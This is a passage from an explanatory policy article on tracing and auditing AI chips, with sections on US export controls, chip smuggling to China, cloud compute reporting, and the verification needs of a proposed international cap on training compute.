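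A chip's location and usage can be sensitive too. A government may not want the United States to know where its military data centres are, and a company may not want its supplier to know how busy its chips are. A check that only measures signal delay reveals just the chip's identity and approximate distance. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how the equipment is running, so customers have more reason to worry.

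These worries could reduce sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and Nvidia denied that there were any. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), by a former Republican congressman, argues that the chip provisions would harm the American industry. Some buyers may turn to Chinese chips. The effect on other customers is less clear, because a buyer who could prove where its chips were might get a licence faster. That would be valuable in the five countries where one has been needed since November.

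### Auditing the computation

An auditor has to look at the cloud provider's records to learn how much computation a tenant has used. Avellar and Grunewald propose that large providers report each customer's total computation twice a year, using the same calculation that gave about 10²⁴ operations for Brackwater's 320 chips over 90 days. If the provider cannot measure the share of peak speed the customer achieved, it would assume a standard value or estimate it from electricity use. The auditor would then compare the total with the provider's bills. A provider that hid a customer's work would have to explain why so many of its chips appeared to have earned no revenue.

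The auditor has to recognise the same customer at different providers, but does not need to read the customer's data. Suppose a developer wants 4 × 10²⁴ operations and providers must report any customer who uses more than 2 × 10²⁴. The developer could rent 320 chips for 90 days from each of four providers, and none would report it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. But if the developer used a different company at each provider, the auditors would again have to find out who controlled those companies. Auditors may therefore need ownership records to add up one developer's computing, even though chips can be located without them.

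### What a compute cap would need

No international compute cap exists. Under such a cap, many states would accept the same limit on training, and each would declare its large clusters so that the others could check them. Chip export controls differ because one state uses them to try to keep its products out of a few destinations, against the wishes of the governments there.

| Tracing question | US export control | International compute cap |
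|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chip? | Needed to find out who broke the rules | Useful for finding undeclared chips |
| Who owns the buyer? | Can decide whether a sale needs a licence | Needed if one owner might divide training among several companies |
| Where is the chip? | Essential | Essential |
| Who holds it? | Needed to find diverted chips | Essential, because somebody has to admit inspectors |
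| Who trains on it? | Rarely mattered before November 2026 | Essential, at least to connect all the work on one model |

A cap on the size of training runs applies to the model, so inspectors could in principle check a run's size without knowing the developer's name. But a developer can train a model for a month on one cluster, then copy the weights to another and continue there. Each cluster's records would show a permitted run, even if the two together exceeded the cap. Inspectors would have to establish that both runs produced the same model, and knowing who ordered them would be the easiest way to do so.

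Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a technical way to link chips to declared training runs. Chips would occasionally save a small record of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether the saved weights matched a run the developer had declared. Somebody would also have to monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build a large cluster from chips outside the system.

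The level of the cap largely determines how hard it would be to police. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

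Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the draft leaves a wide margin. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have been about four times the limit.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for larger projects, which use thousands of advanced chips. The layers are security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If a government defeated one layer, another might still expose it. They conclude that states could eventually verify such agreements, but that some of the technology still needs research.

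The next table shows how large a secret cluster would have to be to reach different caps in 90 days, assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak speed and each eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, before cooling.

| Cap on one training run | Chips needed | Servers | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 40 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 400 | 4 megawatts |
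| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 4,000 | 40 megawatts |

A 40-megawatt data centre needs a grid connection that an electricity company will have on record, and satellites can often see its cooling equipment, but the smallest cluster would fit in an ordinary industrial unit. Anyone hiding a cluster could also use fewer chips and train for longer. As developers learn to get the same results from less computation, a cap that stays at 10²⁶ would gradually allow more capable models, so governments might have to lower it to a level that is harder to check.

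### Does today's smuggling show that a cap would fail?

The United States has authority over the chips wherever they go, and one American company designs most of them, yet hundreds of thousands have probably reached China. A cap of 10²⁴ would require inspectors to find clusters of about 320 chips, which is close to the 200 or 300 that one Chinese vendor said customers ordered at a time.

The United States has spent little on preventing chip smuggling. BIS had about $191 million in fiscal 2025 for all its work, which covers far more than chips. The administration's request of $450 million for fiscal 2027 would more than double that, but would still be about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in the previous year. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) noted that BIS had one export control officer for the whole of South-East Asia and Australasia. The smuggling so far therefore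 shows more about thinly staffed enforcement than about what a well-funded inspectorate could achieve. Even with more inspectors, though, the United States could not have forced a data centre in Shenzhen to admit them.

A cap could change that because China would have agreed to it. Chinese companies can legally own smuggled Nvidia chips today, but under a cap an undeclared cluster would break Chinese law, and Chinese officials could demand the contracts and computer logs that American prosecutors cannot get. Singapore and Malaysia would be enforcing their own commitments rather than another country's rules. With a cap in place, Singapore's police might also have received an answer sooner when they asked the United States for help with Super Micro.

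This reply is convincing for smugglers and private companies, but much weaker for a government that signs the agreement and cheats. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections when it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, and the inspectors missed it because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country. A cap would need a similarly broad search for undeclared clusters, using intelligence, electricity data and informants as well as chip counts.

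*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on deterrence between the great powers instead. The authors argue that states will hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage the project. They would still track chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. A state that relied on sabotage would mostly need to find the largest projects, not every cluster of 320 chips. However, it could attack a data centre because it was mistaken about what the centre was doing.

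More money and wider cooperation would not recover the chips that have already disappeared. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 2,000 clusters that could each reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. For a cap of 10²⁶, they would be enough for about 20 clusters, and someone would first have to gather them from many owners. A register that started today would contain none of them, and their owners have no reason to install location software.

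Hidden chips will also wear out slowly. If they failed at the 0.45% a year that the American supercomputing centre recorded, about 96% would still work after ten years, although harder use and poor maintenance would raise the failure rate. Old chips matter less each year under export controls, because American companies move to faster ones. A cap would stop everyone's training runs from growing, so a hidden H100 would keep much more of its importance.

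Governments could offer amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips, or buy the chips from them. An owner who had paid $50,000 for an H100 would presumably want a good price. If the United States bought the chips, it would be paying for goods exported in violation of its own law.
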